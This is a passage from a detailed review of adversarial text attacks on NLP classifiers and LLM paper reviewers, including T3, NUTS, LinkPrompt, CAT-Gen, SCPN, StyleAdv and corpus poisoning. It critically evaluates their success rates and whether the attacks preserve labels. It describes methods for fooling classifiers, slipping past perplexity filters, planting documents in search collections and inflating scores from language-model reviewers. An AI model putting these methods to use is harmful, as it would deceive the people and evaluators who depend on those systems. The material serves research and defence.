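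Another example is much better evidence of an error. A reviewer wrote "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around" and finished with "this place is awful ! ! !". T3 added a copy of the first sentence to the front of the review, with "donkeys" changed to "chickens". The prediction went from most negative to most positive, although nothing in the added sentence could make the review positive.

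### One vector for the sentence or one for each word

T3 has two forms. T3(SENT) changes the root vector, so one change can affect every word. T3(WORD) changes the vectors of individual words, so it can replace one word without affecting the rest, such as turning "I had an emergency situation" into "I had an appalled situation". For a ten-word sentence, T3(WORD) can adjust 3,000 numbers and T3(SENT) can adjust 300.

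Wang and colleagues tested both forms on BERT and a second model for each task. The second model was BiDAF for question answering and SAM, a network that uses attention to summarise a review, for sentiment. The sentiment models had to predict a review's exact star rating, from one to five.

| Measure | No attack | T3(SENT) | T3(WORD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment accuracy, BERT | 0.703 | 0.363 | 0.007 |
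| Sentiment accuracy, SAM | 0.704 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Question answering, BERT, exact match | 81.2 | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| Question answering, BiDAF, exact match | 60.0 | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| Share of reviews where raters preferred this form's language | – | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| Share of passages where raters preferred this form's language | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Sentiment accuracy, people | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
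| Question answering, people, F1 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 82.9 |

T3(WORD) fools the models more often than T3(SENT), but its text reads less well. Wang and colleagues attribute T3(SENT)'s better language to the decoder, which can use the grammar more fully when it generates the whole sentence from the root. Generating from the root also leaves the search fewer ways to reach the target label.

People, however, recognised a review's sentiment or a passage's answer about equally well with both forms, even though T3(WORD)'s sentences were clumsier. Raters' preference for one form's language is therefore weak evidence of which form is more valid.

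### Making a model give a chosen answer

T3 is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses which wrong output the classifier should give. For sentiment, the target was five stars for reviews rated below three stars and one star for those rated above three. T3(WORD) reached the target on 99.0% of reviews against BERT and 95.6% against SAM. Seq2Sick, an earlier gradient-based method, reached it on 97.4% and 93.3% when restricted to editing the added sentence.

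The difference was larger in question answering, where the baseline was the universal trigger of Wallace and colleagues. The table gives the share of questions for which the model returned exactly the attacker's answer.

| Victim | T3(SENT) | T3(WORD) | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 32.1% | 43.4% | 1.4% |
| BiDAF | 53.3% | 71.2% | 21.2% |

T3 has a big advantage here because it writes a new sentence for each question and can reuse the question's words. Wallace and colleagues had reported higher success rates against BiDAF, but each of their triggers targeted one type of question and contained an answer of that type. T3's fake answer often didn't fit the question. For "What did he do to his feet at night?", the added sentence was "She did for her ft in evening Donald Trump", and the model returned the name. Word overlap apparently affected the model's choice more than whether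 the answer was of the right type.

An attacker can also fix only the position of the answer within the added sentence and use the search to find the words that go there. T3(WORD) lowered BERT's F1 to 33.2 this way, compared with 47.3 when the attacker chose the answer in advance.

Wang and colleagues conclude from these position attacks that BERT is less robust than BiDAF, because BERT lost 55.4 points of F1 and BiDAF lost 53.0. But BERT started 18 points higher and kept 37% of its original score, compared with 25% for BiDAF, which suggests that BERT is more robust.

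### Transfer to other models

Wang and colleagues then gave the T3(WORD) sentences to models that the search had not used.

| Sentences | BERT, F1 | BiDAF, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 70.6 |
| T3(WORD), made against a model of the same design | 36.4 | 22.5 |
| T3(WORD), made against the other design | 57.6 | 34.5 |
| AddSent | 52.6 | 32.0 |

The sentences transferred well between models of the same design, but they did slightly less damage than AddSent's when transferred between different designs. In this test, the vector search therefore gave no advantage to an attacker who didn't know the victim model's design.

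In sentiment classification, sentences made against one design still produced the attacker's chosen rating about half the time on the other. TextFooler, a black-box method that replaces words, produced the chosen rating 4% and 11% of the time when it could edit only the added sentence. The paper also reports an untargeted success rate, which is the share of reviews the model misclassifies after the attack, including those it misclassified before. BERT already misclassified 29.7% of the reviews, so TextFooler, with an untargeted rate of 31.8%, had almost no effect.

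T3(SENT), the more readable form, transferred less well to a second BERT with different parameters. Its sentences produced the chosen rating for 21.7% of reviews, compared with 82.0% for T3(WORD). Jia and Liang found the reverse in 2017, when grammatical distractors kept their effect on other models and random-looking strings lost much of theirs. Unlike those strings, T3(WORD) sentences start from a real sentence and usually keep much of it.

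### One phrase from random noise

NUTS uses the same kind of generator and decoder as Zhao and colleagues' attack to turn a vector of random noise into words. Song and colleagues trained theirs on a collection of a billion words. They put the decoded phrase in front of a batch of texts with the same label, run the classifier and follow the gradient back to the noise vector n:

new n = projection of (n + η × gradient of the classifier's loss)

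Here η sets the size of the step. If a step takes n more than 10 from its starting point, the projection moves it straight back to a distance of 10. A smaller limit made the attack less successful, and a much larger one produced unnatural phrases, because the generator had learned to handle only vectors that look like ordinary random noise. Like T3, the search has to work around the choice of single words, which is not differentiable. NUTS passes real words to the classifier and uses an approximation only to compute the gradient.

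The search takes 1,000 steps and can easily end in a poor place, so NUTS runs it from 256 random starting points. It then ranks the resulting phrases by

classifier accuracy with the phrase + 0.05 × average loss of GPT-2 on the phrase

and picks the lowest total. GPT-2 is a language model, and its loss is low when each word is a likely continuation of the words before it. With this weighting, a phrase that leaves the classifier's accuracy 10 points higher can still win if its GPT-2 loss is more than 2 lower.

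Re-ranking barely weakened the attack. The best eight-word phrase lowered accuracy on negative film reviews to 7.68% without re-ranking and to 8.55% with it. Re-ranking lowered the GPT-2 loss from 8.88 to 6.65, which means that GPT-2 gave the average word a probability about nine times as high.

The table compares NUTS's eight-word triggers with those from Wallace and colleagues' word-by-word search. The last column gives the lowest accuracy from 256 random phrases written by the same generator, with no gradient search.

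| Texts | No trigger | NUTS | Word-by-word search | Best random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 26.95% | 15.51% | 43.23% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 8.55% | 2.85% | 39.69% |
| Entailed pairs | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.52% | 3.26% | 0.00% | 8.01% |
| Contradictory pairs | 79.83% | 26.78% | 23.02% | 42.79% |

The gradient helps on film reviews. On negative reviews, it helps most with three-word triggers. The best random phrase of that length left accuracy at 66.78%, while NUTS found "combined energy efficiency", which lowered it to 19.96%. For entailed pairs, the search doesn't help, because almost any extra claim in front of the hypothesis has the same effect and usually changes the correct label.

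NUTS's triggers also worked on other models. Triggers made against an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. When Song and colleagues moved triggers between classifiers trained on two collections of film reviews, accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points.

### How much success does fluency cost?

On negative reviews, the NUTS trigger was "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", and the baseline's was "sunny vitality blessed lifetime lifetime counterparts without pitfalls". Some of the baseline's advantage, the gap between 8.55% and 2.85%, may come from expressing an opinion rather than from its freedom to ignore grammar. "Sunny" and "blessed" are cheerful words, and the baseline's three-word trigger, "vividly riveting soar", reads like praise for a film. The ban on listed sentiment words did not keep these out.

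Arockiaraj and colleagues show that triggers can be both readable and effective when they are allowed to express an opinion openly. Their search allowed sentiment words, and its readable triggers lowered accuracy on positive reviews to about 4%, compared with 8.6% for the unreadable ones. Openly hostile phrases are easy to write in good English, but adding them to a review leaves its correct label in doubt.

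Song and colleagues argue that naturalness and success are not inherently opposed. Among their 256 eight-word candidates for negative reviews, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and GPT-2's loss was only −0.08. This fits with the finding that re-ranking reduces the attack's success only slightly. However, all the candidates came from a generator trained to write English, so the correlation covers only a narrow range of quality and doesn't measure what an attacker gives up by using that generator.

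Comparisons with freer searches suggest that restricting the search weakens the attack, but by widely varying amounts. BERT's sentiment accuracy was 0.363 under T3(SENT) and 0.007 under the freer T3(WORD), while NUTS was within 6 points of its baseline on negative reviews. Running that baseline from 256 starting points and re-ranking its triggers as NUTS does did not make them more natural, so NUTS's advantage in fluency comes from the generator.

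### What the human studies measured

Song and colleagues showed workers 675 texts and asked whether each was natural. Five people judged each text.

| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 83.1% | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| With a NUTS trigger | 44.3% | 50.5% | 5.2% |
| With a baseline trigger | 22.8% | 72.0% | 5.2% |

When workers saw two triggers side by side, they chose the NUTS trigger as more natural 77.8% of the time and the baseline trigger 10.9% of the time. When the triggers were attached to the original text, the figures were 61.2% and 21.7%. The advantage shrinks because a universal phrase is unrelated to the text that follows it.

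These ratings show that NUTS's texts are harder to spot than the baseline's, although people still found half of NUTS's texts unnatural. Two online grammar checkers found a much smaller difference. For the film-review triggers, one reported errors in 12.5% of NUTS's words and 15.6% of the baseline's, and the other reported 21.9% and 28.1%. Each method's six triggers total only 32 words, so the first checker found four errors for NUTS and five for the baseline, and the second found seven and nine.

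The workers did not say whether a review with a trigger was positive or negative, or whether a premise still entailed its hypothesis. The study therefore measures how noticeable the attack is, but not whether the text keeps its original label.

Wang and colleagues gave human workers 100 original and 100 altered texts for each task and took the majority answer. The workers' accuracy on sentiment fell from 0.95 on the original texts to 0.82 on the altered ones, a much smaller drop than the models'. But the two scores may not measure quite the same thing. People rarely guess an exact star rating 95% of the time, so the workers probably chose only between positive and negative, while the models had to predict the number of stars.

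In question answering, T3 lowered human F1 by about 8 to 9 points. The fairer comparison is with AddOneSent, which also used one sentence per question and lowered human F1 by only 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues instead compare T3 favorably with AddSent, which lowered it by about 14 points, but that figure is inflated because AddSent keeps the worst of several results.

Most of the workers' wrong answers did not match the fake one, so many errors may have other causes. Wang and colleagues point to their method of breaking ties between workers, which picked an answer at random. When they instead picked the answer closest to the correct one, the T3(WORD) score rose from 82.9 to 89.2. But that rule can only raise a score, and it would presumably also raise the 91.0 on the original passages, so the result doesn't show that the real loss was under 2 points.

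To judge the quality of the language, Wang and colleagues asked workers only to choose between T3(SENT) and T3(WORD). Two thirds preferred T3(SENT), but the output of both could still sound strange next to real text. T3(SENT) produced the grammatical sentence "Donald Trump serves her supper", but also the ungrammatical "The company , that had their ad shown for free ad two".

T3's validity results apply to added sentences, which leave the original evidence in place. Wang and colleagues later included T3's root-vector form in *Adversarial GLUE*, among the attacks that manipulate a sentence's structure. Its success rate on film reviews fell from 97.7% to 10.5% after they filtered for transfer, similarity and human agreement.

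### Text that only a language model finds natural

Later attacks put fluency directly into the search. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, search word by word as Wallace and colleagues did, but minimise

attack loss − α × average probability of each trigger word given the words before it

A larger α favours likelier word sequences. The attacker searches for a trigger using RoBERTa, a general language model, then uses the trigger against classifiers that someone else has built by training RoBERTa on a few labelled examples. The attacker never sees those classifiers or their data.

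On each of six tasks, at least one value of α gave a success rate above 70%, and at least one setting beat the same search with α at zero. This compares the best of several settings with a single one, so it doesn't prove that the search can produce more fluent triggers without lowering the success rate. ChatGPT judged the new triggers more natural than the old ones in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the task and length.

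The triggers include "Loading Results View" and "Related Articles Sega Console Controller". They look like scraps from a web page, so a model trained on web text may well assign them a high probability, but Xu and Wang acknowledge that people still find them unnatural. A low language-model loss is therefore weak evidence that a person would overlook the text, and so is the GPT-2 score in NUTS.

Five-word triggers also changed 24% of GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers on short film reviews and 62% on news topics. These figures are hard to interpret because an answer counted as correct only if the right label appeared within the first five tokens. A strange phrase could make the model start its reply differently without changing its classification, and the test did not compare the triggers with random phrases.

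Fluent triggers do get past automatic filters more easily. Xu and Wang tested a filter that deletes any word whose removal makes the text much more predictable. On film reviews, the filter lowered the success rate of seven-word triggers from the older search by 49 points, but left the average LinkPrompt trigger about as effective as before. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews by 9.8 points.

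*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a similar attack on search engines. The attack searches a continuous space for documents to plant in a collection so that the search engine will return them. A filter that measured how predictable the text was could hardly tell these documents from the real top results, but it easily caught those made by an older word-replacement method. A planted document doesn't have to preserve any label, so this attack avoids the question of validity that arises with classifiers.

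## Generating text with one attribute changed

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels a knife review correctly, but mislabels it after a controlled-generation model rewrites it as an equally enthusiastic review of a phone case. The classifier must be relying partly on the product. Attackers can change the sentence structure or style in the same way. The test works only if neither the chosen attribute nor anything else the rewrite changes affects the correct label.

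### How CAT-Gen rewrites a review

Wang and colleagues' CAT-Gen attack, which changed the product category of Amazon reviews, uses an encoder, a decoder and a small network called the projector. The projector turns a category name into a vector of 256 numbers. The method has three stages.

1. **Copying.** The encoder turns a review into a vector z, and the projector turns its category into a vector c. The decoder learns to reproduce the review from the two vectors. Meanwhile, a separate classifier learns to recognise a review's category.
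2. **Changing the category.** The decoder now receives z together with the vector of a different category. The category classifier, whose parameters stay fixed, scores the output, and training adjusts the decoder until its reviews look as if they belong to the new category. Like T3, CAT-Gen uses blends of words during training instead of single words.
3. **Searching.** For each review, the attack generates a version for every other category and keeps the one with the highest loss:

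a* = the category a′ that maximises −log p(y | the review rewritten for a′)

Here y is the original label and p is the probability the victim assigns to it. Suppose a positive review gets a probability of 0.9 for "positive" when rewritten for kitchen goods, 0.6 for phones and 0.2 for CDs. The search returns the CD version.

The method doesn't need matching pairs of reviews about different products, but no component checks the sentiment of the output. Wang and colleagues trained the category classifier on 60,000 reviews per category, balanced by sentiment, so that the decoder would not learn to associate a category with praise or complaint. The decoder can still change the sentiment of an individual review, because the copying stage rewards it for reproducing words but gives no extra weight to a word that carries the whole opinion.

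### Fluency and overlap with the original

The experiments used ten product categories and reviews of up to 25 tokens. The attacked classifier was a convolutional network trained on 80,000 positive and 80,000 negative reviews. Wang and colleagues compared CAT-Gen with TextFooler and NL-adv, two attacks that replace individual words.

| Measure | TextFooler | NL-adv | CAT-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 overlap with the original | 68.9 | 64.3 | 38.8 |
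| Perplexity, model trained on Google's Billion Words | 1853.7 | 964.3 | 729.5 |
| Perplexity, model trained on Wikipedia | 1805.4 | 1188.5 | 868.7 |
| Perplexity, model trained on news | 336.7 | 479.9 | 358.9 |

BLEU-4 measures how many runs of one to four words a text shares with the original, and identical texts score 100. Wang and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of diversity, but it also means that less of the original is left. The score doesn't show whether the text has a new product name or a new opinion.

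Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per word, so lower values mean more predictable text. CAT-Gen's text had the lowest perplexity under two of the three language models, while TextFooler's was slightly lower under the third.

### Accuracy on all outputs and on successes

As the search expanded to more categories, the victim classifier's accuracy over all the rewritten reviews fell from about 90% to roughly 80%. For most reviews, no change of category produced an error. Wang and colleagues add that accuracy falls close to zero if they keep only the successful attacks, but this doesn't measure the attack's strength, because an attack counts as successful only if the classifier gets the example wrong.

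Even the ten-point fall could occur without any fault in the classifier. Suppose the decoder reverses the sentiment of 1% of its outputs by mistake, and a perfect classifier labels every output correctly. The search generates nine versions of each review, so if the reversals are independent, 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%, of reviews will have at least one reversed version. The search picks the version for which the classifier gives the original label the lowest probability, so it will pick a reversed version whenever there is one. The perfect classifier would then appear to lose almost nine points of accuracy.

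### Did the sentiment survive?

Wang and colleagues report no human check of the labels, so their published examples are the main evidence of whether the labels are correct. In one example, an enthusiastic knife review becomes a review of an "amazing case" used "for a long time". The new version adds the words "only problem", but most readers would still call it positive. The classifier labelled it negative, which looks like a real error.

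In another example, a book reviewer complains that the book is "lacking in good directions". CAT-Gen's kitchen version says "covered in good directions" instead, and the prediction changes from negative to positive. This edit has nothing to do with kitchens, and it turns one of the review's two complaints into something like praise. The new review still begins "not as helpful as i wanted", so its correct label is unclear.

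In a third example, a reader praises a mystery as "not as predictable as some", which becomes "not as predictable as pictured" in the clothing version. Unpredictability is good in a mystery, but in a clothing review the new phrase resembles "not as pictured", a common complaint about online purchases. The classifier's answer of "negative" is probably wrong, since the review also praises the fabric, but it is easier to defend than the attack's assumed label suggests.

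Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2022), in *DoCoGen*, made the same kind of change with a method that keeps more of the original review. They wanted to produce training data for new product categories, not to attack a classifier. Their program deletes words and short phrases that point more strongly to the old category than to the new one. A language model, T5, then fills the gaps with text suited to the new category. The rest of the review stays in place, so an opinion should be less likely to disappear than when a decoder rewrites every word. In one example, a disappointed review of a knife with a slightly bent blade becomes a disappointed review of a slightly flimsy iPod.

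Calderon and colleagues also discard a rewritten review if a classifier doesn't assign it to the new product category. The classifier doesn't check sentiment, so a review whose sentiment had changed could still be kept.

### Another explanation for strong transfer

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attacks depended on one particular network. They collected 1,000 successful examples from each method, then trained a new classifier of the same kind and an LSTM, which is a different kind of network.

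| Classifier | TextFooler examples | NL-adv examples | CAT-Gen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original victim | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same design, retrained | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| LSTM | 85.6% | 80.5% | 51.5% |

Most of the word-replacement examples no longer fooled the classifier after retraining, so they had relied on quirks of one trained network. About half of CAT-Gen's examples still fooled it. Wang and colleagues take this difference as evidence that CAT-Gen's attacks are more natural and meaningful.

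A change in the correct label would produce the same result. If "lacking" becomes "covered" and the review now reads as praise, any competent classifier will label it positive, so the example will transfer to all of them. If the rewriting had reversed the sentiment of half the 1,000 examples, a perfect new classifier would score 50% against the original labels, very close to both of CAT-Gen's results.

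This doesn't show that half the labels changed, because two classifiers trained on the same reviews might also share a real weakness, such as associating a product name with complaints. We can't tell from transfer which explanation is right, but we could from a few hundred human labels. Any wrong labels would also affect the experiments in which Wang and colleagues used the examples as training data, because the classifier would learn the mistakes.

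### Changing the syntax

Word order seems a safer attribute to change than product category, because the content can stay the same. The syntactically controlled paraphrase network, or SCPN, takes a sentence and a target structure and produces a paraphrase with that structure. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained it on more than 50 million sentence pairs. Each pair consisted of an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart into English. Translation often changes a sentence's structure, so the pairs contain many natural examples of restructuring.

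A program called a parser then labelled the structure of each sentence. SCPN learned to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the structure of the second. The decoder generates each word using both the first sentence and the relevant part of the second sentence's structure.

A full structure is awkward for an attacker to specify, so Iyyer and colleagues use a template that contains only its top two levels. For "She drove home.", the template is a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full structure for SCPN. The attack tries ten templates chosen at random from the 20 most common and filters out paraphrases that differ too much from the original. It succeeds if the victim misclassifies at least one remaining paraphrase.

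Iyyer and colleagues attacked an LSTM classifier on film-review sentiment and on SICK, a set of short sentence pairs for natural language inference. They compared SCPN with back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back without controlling its structure.

| Measure | SCPN | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: share of sentences with a successful attack | 41.8% | 20.2% |
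| Film reviews: validity according to people | 77.1% | 68.1% |
| Inference: share of pairs with a successful attack | 33.8% | 20.4% |
| Inference: validity according to people | 77.7% | 81.0% |

The success figures appear to be shares of all held-out examples, including those that the victim misclassified before the attack. The victim's accuracy on film reviews was about 83%, so the attack success rate as defined earlier would be closer to 50% than 42%. To measure validity, Iyyer and colleagues had three workers label each of 100 successful examples per method and task, then compared these labels with the original ones.

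Some examples are convincing. Rewriting "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" changed the prediction but not the meaning. Other paraphrases lost part of the content. One dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of a review because the new structure had no place for those words. Another said only that a film's characters were "built", where the review had called them "very creatively constructed".

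These losses result from the method, since a template that doesn't suit a sentence forces the network to leave something out. In a separate test of 100 paraphrases that Iyyer and colleagues had not selected for fooling a classifier, workers rated 18.3% as not being paraphrases. The figure for ordinary back-translation was 17.7%, so most of the problem came from automatic paraphrasing rather than from controlling syntax.

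### Changing the style

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes StyleAdv, an attack that rewrites a text in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, tweets, romantic poetry or song lyrics. It uses an existing system called STRAP, in which a paraphrasing model first rewrites the text in plain language, removing most of its style. A second model then adds the new style. For biblical style, for example, this model is trained to turn plain paraphrases of biblical sentences back into the originals. STRAP therefore needs examples of each style but no translations between them.

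The attack submits the rewritten versions to the victim and needs only the victim's top label for each. If several versions fool the victim, the attack keeps the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's. If none does, the attack generates new versions from a different random seed and continues until it succeeds or has made 50 queries.

Qi and colleagues attacked three pretrained networks, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, and compared StyleAdv with SCPN and with Zhao and colleagues' search through sentence vectors. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three networks.

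| Task | StyleAdv | SCPN | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 91–96% | 53–65% | 26–48% |
| News topics | 58–90% | 31–51% | not run |
| Hate speech | 31–59% | 1–8% | not run |

StyleAdv's texts also contained fewer grammatical errors than SCPN's on every task. Qi and colleagues suggest that both paraphrasing attacks did worse on hate speech because it contains many abusive words, which largely determine the label and are hard to paraphrase.

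Allowing 50 attempts makes the success rates hard to interpret. If each rewrite independently had a 5% chance of changing the classifier's answer, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Attempts on the same sentence aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a success rate above 90% does not imply that most style changes fool the classifier. Qi and colleagues also did not compare StyleAdv with plain paraphrases given the same number of attempts, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from style.

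To check validity, three annotators judged whether 200 successful film-review examples from each attack had the same sentiment as the originals. The majority said yes for 49.5% of StyleAdv's examples, 43% of SCPN's and only 3% of those from the vector search. Multiplying StyleAdv's 91.5% success rate against BERT by 49.5% gives a valid success rate of about 45%.

Annotators judged that half of the successful attacks changed the sentiment, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that style is irrelevant to sentiment and that STRAP preserves sentiment. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a paper about attacks that plant a hidden trigger in training data, also suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's correct label.

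### One attack, several validity figures

SCPN's validity on film reviews was 77.1% in Iyyer and colleagues' original paper and 43% in Qi and colleagues' test. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, later found 51.5% for SCPN and 32.2% for StyleAdv. They judged only 33 SCPN examples and 31 StyleAdv examples, so each percentage could easily be off by 15 points or more. Their results are too imprecise to show which attack is more valid, but both are well below 77.1%.

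Part of the gap may come from differences in what the studies asked annotators to do. Iyyer and colleagues' workers labelled the altered sentence, while annotators in the two later studies compared its sentiment with that of the original. Better victim classifiers may also contribute to the gap. Suppose a program writes 1,000 paraphrases and accidentally reverses the sentiment of 100.

| Share of paraphrases the victim reads correctly | Errors on the 900 valid ones | Correct answers on the 100 reversed ones | Validity of the apparent successes |
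|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 153 | 83 | 65% |
| 92% | 72 | 92 | 44% |

The two percentages in the first column are close to the accuracy of Iyyer and colleagues' LSTM and of Qi and colleagues' BERT on ordinary film reviews. Both middle columns count as successful attacks. The paraphrases are the same in both rows, but they look much less valid against the better classifier, because it makes fewer real mistakes and detects more of the reversals. A validity figure therefore depends on the classifier attacked, and one measured on an old classifier will probably be too high for a newer one.

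### When is an attribute irrelevant?

Wang and colleagues say that their attributes leave the label unchanged "by definition". This is reasonable for a collection of reviews as a whole. If every category has as many positive reviews as negative ones, knowing the category doesn't help predict the sentiment.

Changing the category of a review can also change its label. "It put me to sleep in ten minutes" is praise for a pillow and a complaint about a film. This problem comes up constantly with DoCoGen's method. When it turned a film review into an airline review, it removed "well-paced" and "interesting" along with the words about the story, because these are typical of film reviews. The language model replaced them with "well-groomed" and "professional". That worked, but changing the category often requires new opinion words, and each one could alter the opinion.

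Style is harder to separate from the label because it consists partly of word choice, which also expresses sentiment. STRAP rewrote "stunning lyrical work", a description of a film, as "a mighty work of the lord", which is still praise but no longer obviously about a film. In hate-speech detection, a polite version of an abusive post may no longer be abusive, in which case a classifier that changes its answer is responding to a relevant change in the text.

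Syntax is the attribute most plausibly irrelevant to the label, at least for sentiment. Moving a clause to the front of a sentence rarely turns praise into criticism. SCPN's invalid examples come mostly from words it dropped or changed while rewriting, which a better rewriting model could avoid.

Current language models can make much more precise changes. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding features that a classifier wrongly relies on, makes small edits that remove one feature from a text and then uses a language model to check the result. A human reviewer audited 100 edits that had passed this check and found that 98 removed the intended feature and 94 kept the correct label (49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 inference pairs). The six label errors were mostly subtle, such as an entailed hypothesis that became neutral.

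A single reviewer made these judgements, so the 94% is not directly comparable with the majority votes above. But it suggests that earlier attacks had low validity largely because they used weak rewriting models and lacked checks. If an attacker searched through many such edits for ones that changed the prediction, more than 6% of those found would still be invalid.

### Style changes in papers reviewed by language models

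Researchers now apply the same idea to language models that review scientific papers. These models output a score instead of a class, and the researchers assume that two versions of a paper with the same content deserve the same score. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) searches for any rewording that raises the score, but other studies change one chosen attribute.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, used StyleAdv against four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model review the original paper, then looked for passages whose wording overlapped with the review, assuming these passages had influenced the review most. They rewrote the sentences containing them in the style of the Bible and kept the version that raised the total score most. The total combined eight scores, such as originality and clarity, each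 from 1 to 10. A rise of one point in the total counted as a success.

On 523 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the attack succeeded 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. It raised the total score by an average of 2.9 to 4.7 points out of 80, or about half a point per individual score.

Much of this rise may come from repeated scoring rather than the change of style. The attack made 25 to 32 queries per paper on average and kept the best result. The models' scoring was partly random, so the same paper could get a slightly different total each time, and the best of many totals would often beat the first by a point even if the paper never changed. Lin and colleagues' statistical test compares the attacked score with the original, so it doesn't correct for this selection. An attack that only inserted stray punctuation succeeded 77% to 87% of the time. There is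 no obvious reason for stray punctuation to work almost as well as a change of style, unless the search itself accounts for a large part of both results.

The evidence that the papers kept their meaning is also weak. Lin and colleagues compared the original and rewritten sentences using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of their word vectors, and got 0.856. But in the same study, human reviews of different papers averaged 0.847 when compared with each other, so a score of 0.856 is compatible with large changes in content. Readers who saw the original and altered papers side by side identified the altered one 73% of the time, although they seldom found the paragraph that had changed.

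*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem of selection by comparing the scores of paired versions of a paper instead of searching for the highest score. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected, in four ways. Two versions differed in how confident they sounded, and the other two had features typical of native or non-native academic English, without grammatical mistakes. Six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the versions one at a time. The researchers also measured how much each model's scores varied when it reviewed the same text repeatedly.

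All the models favoured the confident versions. The effect of native or non-native English was much smaller and varied between models. Rewording the reviewing instructions did not change the direction of the results.

Whether this is an error depends on whether confidence is separate from content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the scope and evidence of every claim unchanged, and between 57% and 80% of sentences stayed identical, depending on the version. On an automatic test of factual consistency, the confident versions scored 0.965 out of 1 and the cautious versions 0.895. The cautious score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed expressions of doubt and certainty before the comparison, so those expressions explain only part of the difference.

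Their own example shows how difficult the separation is. In the original passage, papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality. The confident version changes this to "invariably differ", a stronger claim about the world, and the cautious version changes it to "tend also to differ", a weaker one. The method in the original passage changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content, but in the cautious version it does so only "while seeking to preserve" it. A careful human reviewer might reasonably prefer a method that preserves content to one that only tries to.

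The cautious versions also differed more from the originals than the confident versions did. Expressions of doubt, such as "appears" or "may", occurred 1.5 times per 1,000 words in the original papers, 0.8 times in the confident versions and 13.6 times in the cautious ones. Expressions of certainty rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 per 1,000 words in the confident versions. The gap between the scores may therefore reflect a penalty for nine times as much hedging more than a reward for sounding sure. Some of that penalty could be fair, since the models also had to judge how clearly each paper was written.

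## Rewriting whole sentences with language models

When an attack changes only the product a text discusses or the style it is written in, there is reason to expect the label to stay the same. Other attacks let a language model change anything in a sentence and rely on constraints, such as a minimum similarity to the original, to preserve the meaning. This gives the search many more ways to change the classifier's prediction, including turning praise into complaint, which only the constraints prevent.

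### A generator trained against the classifier

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, trained a network to write adversarial reviews. Their generator is an autoencoder that first learns to copy Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. They then feed its output into the victim, a sentiment classifier whose parameters stay fixed, and train the generator further on a combined loss:

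L = λ₁ × (λ₂ × reconstruction loss + (1 − λ₂) × similarity loss) + (1 − λ₁) × adversarial loss

- The adversarial loss is the logarithm of the probability that the victim gives to the correct label, so it falls as the victim moves towards the wrong answer.
- The reconstruction loss is low when the generator gives a high probability to the original words.
- The similarity loss compares the average word vector of the new review with that of the original.

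The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between fooling the victim classifier and staying close to the original. Once trained, this grey-box generator generates each adversarial review in one pass, without a search.

As in T3, the victim receives a weighted blend of words during training so that the gradient can pass through. The version used here, the Gumbel-softmax, also adds random noise to every word's score, so the generator sometimes produces words other than the one it scored highest.

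The first version lowered the victim's accuracy to 28.4% on negative reviews but left it at 99.8% on positive ones, probably because adding positive words to every review was the easiest way to reduce the loss. Xu and colleagues balanced the attack by training on whichever class had the higher loss in each batch. But when two annotators read a small sample of the results, they judged that only 12% kept the original sentiment.

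Three further changes aimed to preserve the label:

- **Label smoothing.** The generator no longer tries to make the victim certain of the wrong label. For a negative review, its target is 60% positive and 40% negative, which should discourage it from reversing the sentiment completely.
- **Counter-fitted embeddings.** These are word vectors adjusted with a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms, which pulls apart opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey".
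- **Copying.** The generator writes new words only at the positions that matter most to a classifier, according to its attention weights, and copies the rest.

The team tuned the versions to similar strength, so the annotators' judgements are comparable.

| Generator | Victim's accuracy | Original sentiment kept | Sentiment reversed | Impossible to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75.6% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
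| Label smoothing | 74.3% | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Smoothing and counter-fitted vectors | 76.6% | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| All three changes | 77.4% | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

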